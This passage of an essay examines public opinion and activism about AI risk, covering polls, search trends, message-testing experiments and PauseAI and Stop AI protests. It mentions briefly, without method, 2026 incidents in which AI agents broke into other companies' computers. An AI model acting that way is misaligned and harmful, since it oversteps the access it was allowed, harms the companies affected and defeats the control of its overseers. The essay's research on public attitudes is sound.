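The release of ChatGPT could explain the change in the first row as well as the 2023 warnings could. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before Pew's December survey began, so most Americans first heard of it, or first tried it, between the two surveys. During those months, newspapers wrote about cheating students and threatened jobs as well as extinction. Other polls have the same problem. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that in a poll by MITRE and Harris, the share of Americans who thought AI was safe and secure fell by nine points, to 39%, between November 2022 and July 2023. That period also begins just before ChatGPT's release and ends after both warnings.

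Pew's nearest survey to the superintelligence statement came eight months after it and showed little change. An annual survey would have missed any alarm that lasted only a few weeks. Gallup found an eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026, but people also became more pessimistic about jobs and less trusting of businesses. The statement was about neither of these, so it may not explain the rise.

Public opinion since the break-ins is still mostly unknown. Pew finished its 2026 interviews on 28 June, before the first disclosure. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), published on 29 October, reports more Pew results, but from the same June interviews. Gallup's article does not give the dates of its 2026 interviews, so we can't tell whether its figure comes from before or after the disclosures. A new poll on the incidents would show how alarmed people are now,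 but to show whether alarm has risen, it would have to repeat a question asked before the disclosures.

### Searches for "AI extinction"

Search data are available weekly or daily, so they can show brief reactions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, plotted worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and soon subsided. The AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches.

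A smaller peak in August 2025 was part of a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His family had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Earlier deaths that the press linked to chatbots, in Belgium in 2023 and Florida in 2024, also produced peaks. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through all the public warnings and rose only in late August 2025, during the coverage of Raine's death.

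Like the Kurdi photograph, these stories were about a particular person, and they led people to look for information in a way that statements about humanity did not. But Google Trends reports searches on a relative scale, so a line near zero can still represent many people. "AI extinction" is also an odd search term. A reader frightened by the 2023 statement might well have searched for a signatory's name or "is AI dangerous" instead. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches are a limited measure and that membership and donation records would be better.

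Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people turn away from the subject of AI risk because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own experience to compare with an AI takeover. The first explanation resembles Lifton's account of numbing in the nuclear age and has a similar weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

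### Extinction and loss of control

Surveys about the gravest risks are hard to compare over time because their wording varies so much. Before the pause letter, an Ipsos survey of 24,471 adults in 34 countries asked how likely it was that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world in 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that an average of 27% thought it likely, almost the same as a year earlier. The question was repeated, but "problems around the world" could mean anything from a broken stock exchange to a massacre.

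The best international evidence from after the 2023 statements is *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. The survey covered nine countries, with interviews from 9 to 13 October 2023. In nearly every country, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI. Agreement with the wording of the extinction statement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. Many people therefore had no firm view. Agreeing with the statement is also easy, since people can want governments to reduce a risk without thinking it at all likely.

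"Control" is ambiguous as well. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found in a summer 2025 survey that 85% of Americans were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI. Some of them may have been thinking of a machine that nobody can switch off, but others probably meant something more ordinary, such as software rejecting an insurance claim that nobody has read. Yam and colleagues found that Americans were open to AI doing various healthcare tasks but mostly wanted a human to review its work, and that they were least willing to let it decide insurance claims.

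Futurism reports that 67% of the more than 4,400 American adults in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. This belief is similarly broad, since anyone who expects AI to cause unemployment could share it.

### Did worry about losing control halve?

A claim circulated in 2026 that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit organisation that wants the public to care more about AI, had found worry about loss of control falling from 67% to 36% in two years. But in November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, the first two of whom work at Seismic, had written that this worry was holding steady at about 60%. The two accounts conflict on whether warnings about loss of control have been rapidly losing their audience.

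Neither claim establishes a trend. Trippenbach and colleagues support the 60% by citing two surveys, one by the British government from October 2023 and one by the Seismic Foundation from June 2025. Seismic interviewed about 2,000 people in each of five countries for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Both surveys covered the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but the earlier one also covered Canada, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the later one also covered Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues do not show that the two surveys asked the same question or counted the same answers.

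The claim of a halving probably rests on the same two surveys, since they are nearly two years apart, though the 67% may not come from the British one. The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found 67%, but it can't be the starting point because Reuters and Ipsos ran it after Seismic had finished its interviews.

A difference of 31 points can easily come from how pollsters count. Verasight's 1,509 respondents divided as follows on the loss of human oversight.

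| Answers counted as "concerned" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | 31% |
| Extremely or very concerned | 58% |
| Extremely, very or somewhat concerned | 85% |

Two pollsters could ask the same people this question on the same day and report 31% and 58%, or 58% and 85%. Anyone who took the higher figure as the earlier one would think concern had fallen sharply, although nobody had changed their mind.

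Pew's general measure of concern about AI moved from 52% in the summer of 2023 to 50% in June 2025, almost the same two years. A particular fear can fade while general concern holds steady, especially if people start to worry about jobs instead. But if worry about losing control of AI had halved, it would be a striking exception to the American data, and showing it would require asking the same question more than once. We don't yet know whether that worry rose or fell.

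### AI as a cause of other problems

People who say they are worried about AI rarely put it near the top of a list of problems. In Seismic's five-country survey, respondents ranked the use of AI below problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. As with Gallup's traditional question, this may partly be due to what the pollster asks people to compare. Respondents ranked AI and unemployment as separate problems, although many people worry about AI because they expect it to cause unemployment.

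Seismic's other results suggest this overlap is large. In the same survey, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that the public sees AI as one part of a system that already makes life harder. This is plausible, but a single survey can't show whether distrust of institutions makes people wary of AI or whether something else, such as an insecure job, causes both.

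Swedish results are similar. In a survey published in June 2026 by Futurion (2026), a think tank on working life, Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment, and were more negative overall than people in the five countries Seismic had surveyed the year before. The gap may reflect a difference between countries or a change in attitudes between 2025 and 2026, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

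If people do see AI this way, a low rank understates how much it could matter in politics. Their view of AI also shows which groups they identify with when they worry about it. In these surveys, people worry mostly as workers and parents, or about their own society, and much less as members of a species at risk.

### Photographs and daily contact

One simple prediction is that this worry will fade, as the response to the Kurdi photograph did. Another is that it will last, because people encounter AI every day and new incidents keep happening.

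The first prediction fails if it means that worry fades as quickly as donations did. Pew began its 2023 interviews on 31 July, 62 days after the extinction statement. With a half-life of three days, less than a millionth of the effect of any shock in May would have remained by then. Pew instead found a 14-point rise, and 13 points of it remained a year later.

However, that compares a feeling with an action. The Australian refugee supporters' sympathy also lasted, so by the same measure the response to the photograph was durable too, at least among committed people. Searches for "AI extinction" are the AI data closest to donations, and they peaked and subsided quickly. The Pew figure could therefore remain stable even if the public has largely stopped paying attention to extinction.

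The second prediction matches the level of concern, but there is little evidence for the reasons behind it. About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Use has grown substantially since the summer of 2024, although the exact increase is uncertain because Pew changed its question. Pew's measure of concern moved by one point over the same period. If using AI either worried or reassured people, concern would probably have changed more, unless the two effects cancelled out.

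Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users had very positive opinions of AI, while two thirds of Americans did not trust it to be safe. Using AI may make people like it, or people who like it may use it more. In Gallup's data, young adults have become much more negative about AI while becoming more familiar with it, so familiarity alone has not reassured them. Figures from America's New Majority Project also show concern rising between December 2022 and summer 2023, by 16 points among people very familiar with AI and by 19 points among those slightly familiar.

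New incidents seem to renew attention, since searches peaked after each reported suicide, but it is less clear that they sustain worry. Gallup's figure fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and 2025, while people were encountering AI more often and newspapers were reporting new harms. It recovered in 2026 as more people expected to lose jobs to AI. Public worry seems more like a general unease that shifts from one harm to another than a single fear sustained by incidents.

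The break-ins of 2026 would be a better test, since they were about control of AI and came in quick succession. Quinnipiac University (2026) had already found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Pew's yearly question can show whether the incidents had a lasting effect on opinion, but not whether people were frightened for a month and then got used to them. Civiqs tracks attitudes daily, so it is better suited to detecting a brief reaction.

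## Tests of which AI harms move people to act

Campaigners want to know which worries about AI would get people to sign a petition or come to a meeting. Several organisations have tested this by showing people short messages about different harms. Messages about human extinction came last in two tests designed to find out what makes people act, one American and one British. Neither test shows how many people an extinction message would move to act, though critics of extinction campaigns often cite the results.

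### Choosing the best and worst of four

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling.

| Theme | Result |
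|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling |
| Mental health | The same, mostly because of one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Existential risk performed worst or second-worst of the themes in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People without children ranked the messages about children second, so a theme can appeal to people even when it doesn't concern their own family.

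The unpopular mental health message described an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero instead of negative. A theme's score therefore depends partly on how well the researchers wrote its messages.

When researchers ask people to rate messages one at a time, many give nearly everything a high mark, which makes the messages hard to tell apart. Forcing people to pick the best and worst messages avoids this problem, but it only ranks the messages against each other. A simple way to score a message is to count how often people pick it as best and subtract how often they pick it as worst. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the 18 scores add up to zero. Some messages will therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 are persuasive or none are.

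Two towns with invented numbers show what this leaves out.

| Message | Would sign a petition in town A | Would sign a petition in town B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 4% |
| Children | 38% | 3.8% |
| Weapons | 35% | 3.5% |
| Extinction | 30% | 3% |

If people choose messages in proportion to how persuasive they are, the ranking will be the same in both towns, with extinction last. A campaigner in town A would still do well with the extinction message, while one in town B should probably drop all four.

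The averages also don't show when a small group of people reacts strongly. This is a serious limitation because movements depend on small minorities, such as the 5% of sympathisers who went to the Dutch demonstration. Suppose a message about jobs mildly appeals to everyone and persuades 1 person in 100 to join a group, while a message about extinction bores 97 people in 100 and persuades the other 3 to join. The jobs message would score much higher on the test but recruit only a third as many members.

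Respondents also judged how compelling the messages were without having to act on them, and people are not always good at judging this. For example, focus groups preferred Extinction Rebellion's polite adverts, but the less polite ones got more clicks.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a trial it describes in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The lab tested 11 arguments about the harms of AI on 3,467 people. Environmental damage was most strongly linked to willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

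A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, adds that the participants were British adults, that the lab randomised and pre-registered the trial in March 2026, and that it scored the harms on an index.

| Harm | Index score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post doesn't explain how the lab built the index, so the extinction argument's score of 14 is hard to interpret. It does not mean that 14% of people acted. The lab may have given the most effective argument a score of 100 and scored the others relative to it. In that case, if the environmental argument made 10 more people in 100 willing to act, the extinction argument made about 1.4 more willing. If the environmental argument made only 2 more willing, the extinction argument made about 0.3 more willing.

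The lab might instead have stretched a narrow range of answers over a wider scale. If average willingness on a seven-point scale was 4.3 for the environment and 4.1 for extinction, a formula could turn those averages into 100 and 14. The gap would then look much larger, even though the average answers were almost the same. A campaigner needs the original percentages or averages to choose between arguments.

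According to the post, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing is better evidence of action than a stated intention. But the figure combines participants who read about different harms, and some of them would have signed without reading anything, so on its own it doesn't show that any of the arguments led more people to sign.

The lab had planned to compare signatures more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek money for projects, describes giving different harms to different groups and recording whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign. If the lab divided the 3,467 participants equally between 11 arguments and a control group, each group had about 289 people. With around a quarter signing, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be

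1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 289) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. A trial of that size could distinguish a very effective argument from a useless one, but it could not reliably rank arguments whose effects were within a few points of each other.

The lab also has a position on these questions. In a Truthout article, it urges climate organisers and funders to take up campaigns against data centres, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, according to the funding proposal. This is a good reason for another group to repeat the trial, although it doesn't make the result wrong, and pre-registration limits how far researchers can adjust their analysis to get the answer they want.

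### Jobs in America, water in Britain

The two tests produced similar results for extinction but different results for jobs. Jobs came first in the United States but scored little more than half as much as the environment in Britain, partly because the tests offered different options. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm, and according to the LessWrong post, the British trial did not cover children and AI companions. Each test left out a theme that did very well in the other. Jobs might have come second or third in America if respondents had also seen messages about water and electricity.

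Another possible explanation is that people can find a message compelling but see no way to act on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In Tajfel and Turner's terms, they still believed in an individual solution. That belief is harder to hold about a data centre, because residents can't protect a town's water supply individually. A data centre also needs a permit, so residents have an official to lobby and a deadline for doing so.

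The British lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This fits the protest research, which links a sense of injustice to willingness to act. But the lab did not assign participants to be angry, so people who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier and readier to sign. A study of real petitions by Stefan Leach and colleagues, summarised by Waldron, also gives some reason to doubt that anger moves people to act. It found that petitions expressing more moral outrage spread further on social media but did not collect more signatures. Leach thinks that identifying with a cause and feeling able to make a difference matter more to collective action than outrage does, and that both may be at a disadvantage online.

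### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some researchers who work on present harms from AI, such as biased software, worry that extinction warnings are so effective that they draw concern away from people AI is already hurting. This is called the distraction hypothesis.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of immediate harm or a benefit. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about future catastrophes but did not distract people from present harms, which remained the greater worry.

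This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's harms. It is consistent with climate research from the pandemic, when worry held up better than attention. But the best version of the distraction hypothesis is about the attention of institutions, which an experiment on individual readers can't test. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited sittings, so extinction could crowd out biased hiring software even if people stayed as worried about both as before.

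The experiments also complicate the case against extinction messages, because people who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it. A message can raise concern even if it comes last in a test of what people find compelling.

### Three minutes of reading

Smaller tests also suggest that people respond to warnings about catastrophe. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post about a pilot experiment, reports that participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation, though only 21% said "much more" about concern and 32% about regulation. Participants were reporting their own change of mind just after reading material meant to persuade them, and many would have known which answer the researcher hoped for. A better test would ask about concern in one group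 that had read the material and another that had not, then compare the averages.

Another forum post, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, describes an experiment with short stories that the researchers drafted with ChatGPT in 2023 and edited to match in length and tone. It concludes that vivid stories may raise concern, particularly when they show a person affected by the risk. This finding needs to be replicated, because the identifiable victim effect turned out to be small in research on charity.

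All these tests depend on participants knowing what the messages are about. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research that found the public lacked a good grasp of what AI is or how it works. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, therefore ran a pilot survey of 250 people to find a definition to use consistently in its experiments. Without a shared definition, one reader of an extinction message may picture a chatbot and another a robot army, so the test partly measures what each reader pictured.

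There is almost no evidence about how long these effects last. Trippenbach and colleagues did all their interviews within two days. The published accounts of the British trial mention no follow-up, nor do the summaries of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the outreach pilot. The best available guide may be the research on *The Day After*, which found that the film's effect on people's thoughts faded after several weeks. But the whole country was discussing that broadcast, which made it a much stronger treatment than a few headlines.

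### Death, doubling and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail. Their results provide a partial check on these explanations, because a good explanation should fit both the messages that did well and the one that did badly.

Avoidance of death is the most intuitive of the three, but thoughts of death evidently do not put people off in general. Terror management theory holds that people reminded of their own death become defensive and cling to their existing view of the world, which would lead them to dismiss a warning that everyone will die. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better than messages about inequality, and searches about AI rose after the news of Adam Raine's suicide.

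*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect. This makes the theory a shaky basis for predicting how people will react to a new kind of message, although a single failed replication doesn't refute a large literature.

There is much better evidence that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose something doubles every four months. A person who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months will predict that it will be 10 times its original size after three years. In fact it will have doubled nine times, to 2⁹ = 512 times its original size. People who think about AI this way will underestimate how soon it could become dangerous.

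But people who underestimate exponential growth should underestimate the threat to their jobs as well as the threat of extinction, since the same progress in AI would bring both. The message about jobs ranked first and the one about extinction last, so this bias can't explain the difference by itself. It could still contribute if extinction depends on much greater progress than unemployment does. An experimenter could test this by teaching half the participants how doubling works and seeing whether the extinction message then did better, but nobody seems to have tried.

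The third proposed barrier is that people have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. The research behind this is mainly about memory. It describes the self-reference effect, in which people remember words and facts better when they connect them to themselves. It doesn't follow that people will only care or act when something affects them personally.

Surveys suggest that they often care anyway. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a study by Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning. It found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control topped the list of 16 concerns, though most people in a democracy haven't experienced authoritarian control. In the British trial, too, environmental harm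 beat job loss, which is surely the more personal danger for most readers.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss nuclear war as an apparent exception. They believe that *The Day After* changed public opinion and policy, and they attribute its influence to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and to personal memories of the Second World War. However, the studies Fiske reviewed found that the film did not measurably change opinions on arms control, so there may be no exception to explain. If anything, these findings suggest that familiar images of a catastrophe are not enough to change minds either.

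The LessWrong post gives a different third barrier and attributes it to Trippenbach and colleagues. According to the post, a motivating story needs a hero, a victim and somebody to rescue, but extinction leaves no survivors to root for. This idea is closer to research on identified victims than to research on personal reference. A problem with it is that people read a warning before the disaster, when everyone is still alive to be saved.

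A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the extinction message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Someone who thinks AI will put thousands of people out of work but almost certainly won't kill anyone would prefer the message about jobs even without a psychological barrier. Researchers could check this by asking people how likely they think each harm is before showing them the messages. If the extinction message still came last among people who thought extinction was fairly likely, psychological barriers would be a more plausible explanation.

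Disbelief can also change faster than human psychology. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025 and Social Change Lab ran its trial in March 2026, both before the public knew that AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. People who have read about those incidents may find that loss of control seems less like science fiction.

### Changing the harm without changing the group

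These experiments varied the harm but did not manipulate group identity, and the group under threat changed with the harm. A message about jobs is about workers, one about children is about families, and one about extinction is about humanity. If the jobs message moves more people to act, it could be because unemployment seems more likely than extinction or because people identify more readily with workers than with humanity, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

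Trippenbach and colleagues used answers to 15 questions to sort respondents from five countries into 20 segments. They recommended that campaigners concentrate on two, which they named "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". These segments are useful for buying advertisements, but they aren't groups by Tajfel and Turner's definition, because people don't think of themselves as, for example, Tech-Positive Urbanites.

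To test the identity explanation, researchers would have to keep the harm constant and vary the group it threatens. For example, they could describe the same loss of control over AI to four sets of people. Three sets would each read that it threatened a different group: people in their town, their country, or all of humanity. The fourth would read a description that mentioned no group. They would then measure how strongly each person identified with the group, record who signed a petition, and contact everyone again a month later.

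Such an experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 25% to 29%, it would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.71) / 0.04² ≈ 1,930

people in each set, or more than 7,700 altogether. That is over twice the size of the British trial, but smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined, so the cost is not prohibitive.

The closest evidence comes from Jackson and colleagues, whose passages about robots made people feel somewhat closer to humanity, but they measured prejudice rather than political action. The Extinction Rebellion adverts are a less encouraging hint, since pictures of people a reader might join did worse than pictures of floods.

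### Warnings that did recruit people

Campaigners who lead with extinction can also point to results. ControlAI, a British campaign group, says more than 100 members of the UK Parliament from several parties support its call for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. The LessWrong post, which argues against leading with extinction in public, credits a team of three with winning this support.

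The result doesn't contradict the message tests, because Members of Parliament differ from the general public. Dealing with unlikely disasters is part of their job, and they can question a campaigner in a meeting, which the reader of a one-sentence message can't do. The result shows that extinction can be an effective opening with some audiences, but not that it is the best one, because nobody briefed a comparable group of politicians about jobs. Signing a statement also carries much less political risk than voting against the government.

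Volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, provide some evidence from the public too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, about 100 volunteers a week had been signing up since the Hugging Face break-in became news. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 signed up.

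PauseAI also held protests in three cities that week, so the warning may not have drawn all 681 recruits, and 681 is very few for a group with branches in 17 countries. But even if all of them had been British adults, a random survey sample of 3,467 would most likely have included none. A message test measures the average reaction of people who mostly will never join anything, and a small organisation can multiply its weekly recruits without noticeably changing that average.

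The LessWrong post draws the opposite conclusion from another comparison. About 300 people came to a PauseAI march in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The post treats this gap as real-world confirmation of the British trial's finding. But signing a petition takes much less time than going to a march, so the two numbers would differ even if people cared equally about both causes. The march was also about more than extinction. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that marchers' concerns included labour, democracy and art, and puts the day's total at up to 500.

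### From jobs to catastrophe

Even if nearer harms do mobilise more people, someone worried mainly about catastrophe needs a reason to think that this helps. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday concerns would make AI more salient and so create demand for structural measures against its risks. This could happen if people who start out worried about one harm come to worry about others, or if lawmakers build institutions for one harm and later use them for others.

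The evidence for the first way is thin. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest. Engagious, an American firm that tests messages, ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The firm recommends a story that begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to the Hugging Face break-in and ends with catastrophe. It says this order works with men and women of both ideologies.

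The break-in is useful in this story because it is a real event that resembles the feared one. But the fact that people like the whole story doesn't show that its beginning makes them accept its end. To show that, the firm would have to play the final part alone to some people. Focus groups are also too small to measure differences in persuasion precisely.

People who join a campaign because of jobs may also want policies that do nothing to prevent catastrophe, such as retraining schemes or a tax on automation. Residents who block a data centre protect their water, but the company can build it in another county and train the same model there. The campaign against nuclear tests is a discouraging precedent, because it shrank once the tests moved underground, even though the weapons remained.

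The case for carry-over through institutions is stronger. The LessWrong post describes how the death of Molly Russell, a British girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act. The law covered far more than the kind of content she had seen, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. Testing, incident reporting and independent oversight are useful against many harms, so a regulator created to protect children might one day help prevent a catastrophe.

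In 2025, California's legislature passed a law on AI companions in the same session as one that requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. That timing doesn't show that the first law helped the second pass. The LessWrong post calls the overlap between the two kinds of safeguard its least proven claim. Studying only harms that led to broad laws is also selective, and the post acknowledges that decades of anger over American gun deaths have produced much less.

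### Is it honest to start with something else?

There is also a moral objection. A campaigner who fears extinction above all but talks to residents about their water bills is using their concern to build support for an aim that she hasn't mentioned and that some of them may think is absurd. The LessWrong post comes close to endorsing this when it says, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

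Concealment is wrong, and it could also harm the campaign. An opponent who finds the campaign's website can tell residents that the people at their door have another agenda. Cooperation within a group depends on trust, and members who feel used have good reason to withdraw theirs.

Defenders can reply that a campaigner can start with one concern without hiding a greater one. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may start with his cough rather than his risk of cancer, and few people would call that a lie if the cough is real and she answers truthfully when he asks about cancer. By this standard, a campaigner may start with jobs if she really cares about them and says openly that she also fears something worse, but she may not pretend to care about water. The Engagious story meets this standard because the same audience hears about catastrophe at the end.

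The organisers of the London march handled the problem differently, by presenting the march as a coalition. They told the crowd that they did not all agree, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded both Extinction Rebellion and the new campaign Pull the Plug, said that present and future harms need not be played off against each other. A worker who joins such a march can see that other marchers have come about different concerns.

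Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that being open about a fear of extinction may harm a campaign less than campaigners expect, because hearing about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms. People might still be less willing to join if they came to see the campaign as eccentric. An inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would invite people to sign a petition about jobs or children, tell a random half that the organisers' main fear is human extinction, and compare how many signed in each half.

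## Who has organised over AI

Message tests measure how people react in the few minutes after reading about a harm. By late 2026, there were also enough real campaigns to see who had joined them. People who fear extinction from AI had organised, as had residents near planned data centres and employees of AI companies. The residents already shared a town and the employees a profession, but the extinction campaigners had to recruit strangers in the name of humanity. Comparing the three groups is a rough test of whether existing groups mobilise more easily than new ones.

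### PauseAI's marches

PauseAI wants an international agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came to PauseAI's first British protest. Turnout at protests for a pause has grown since then, though the counts are rough.

| Date | Place | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
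| 2023 | London | 2 |
| May 2024 | London | About 20 |
| June 2025 | London | A few dozen, or about 75 |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 350 |
| November 2026 | London | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 |

The 2024 count comes from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). For the march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) claimed slightly more than 300. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gives the lower figure for San Francisco, and rf-news' *San Francisco* gives the higher one. The counts differ most for 21 November. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of marchers, while *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, from the Russian regional news site Подмосковье сегодня, cited the TASS agency and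 put the number at about 1,000.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller (2026), who directs PauseAI's British branch, claims that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter on his post objected that about half of the marchers in February 2026 came with Pull the Plug, the newer group that co-organised the march. By the commenter's count, the numbers calling for a pause were about 20, 20, 40 and 150. That is just under three doublings between November 2023 and February 2026, or one about every nine months, with most of the growth between the last two counts.

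The November march is a further check, because PauseAI UK organised it. Starting from 150 people, doubling every seven months predicts

150 × 2^(8.7/7) ≈ 355

marchers after 8.7 months. The report of hundreds of marchers is compatible with that, while 1,000 would be far above it. Still, by November the public had heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers and about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so one unusual summer may explain much of the increase. Even if 1,000 people came and the doubling continued, PauseAI would need almost six more years to fill a march of a million. Miller's scenario for a march of that size depends on a catastrophe that frightens millions of people first.

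In Miller's simple model of the growth, people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI. Their thresholds follow a bell curve, and improvements in AI push more people past theirs. In such a model, the number of worried people multiplies much faster at first than later. When the evidence rises from four standard deviations below the average threshold to three, the worried share of the population grows about 43-fold, from 0.003% to 0.13%. When it rises from one standard deviation below the average to the average, the share only triples, from 16% to 50%.

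But a march measures mobilisation, while the model is about concern. Pew's measure of American concern barely changed between the summer of 2023 and June 2026, although AI improved a great deal. Fear of superhuman AI may have risen without changing the answers to Pew's question. If it hasn't, the growth probably came more from PauseAI's own work than from thresholds.

That work resembles what Hahrie Han calls organising. PauseAI trained about 60 volunteers from around the world at a London conference in June 2025, and Miller credits regular social events with keeping people involved for months or years. PauseAI gives local groups a standard talk to deliver and asks them to lobby politicians and arrange transport to protests. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in spring 2026 it had money only until the end of June, but it evidently survived. Gates (2026) argues in *AI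 safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such groups are still badly underfunded, though most of the groups in that roundup wrote their own descriptions.

The number of supporters is less certain than the number of marchers. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days in September 2026, yet PauseAI's busiest week that month brought in 681 volunteers. The two figures may count different things, such as email sign-ups and offers to help.

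PauseAI UK's clearest results involve politicians. In August 2025, 63 of them signed its open letter to Google DeepMind complaining that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google gave the institute early access to the next major version a couple of months later. The letter may have prompted this, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

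### Locked doors and sponsored videos

Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent international ban on AI development and is willing to break the law peacefully to get it. In February 2025 its members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) identifies one of them as Wynd Kaufmyn, 68. A judge sentenced her to two weeks in jail, which meant seven days in practice.

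She began her sentence in August 2026, and her supporters called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. She had previously served short jail terms over other issues, including nuclear disarmament, and her identity as an activist had lasted beyond at least one earlier movement.

But few people followed her example. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that about 20 members attended the press conference before her trial and that no other news outlet came. About 20 also came when the group announced her sentence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. By then Stop AI was shifting its attention from the companies to local legislators. Like the National Woman's Party in its quiet decades, it has members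 who will give up a lot but struggles to recruit more.

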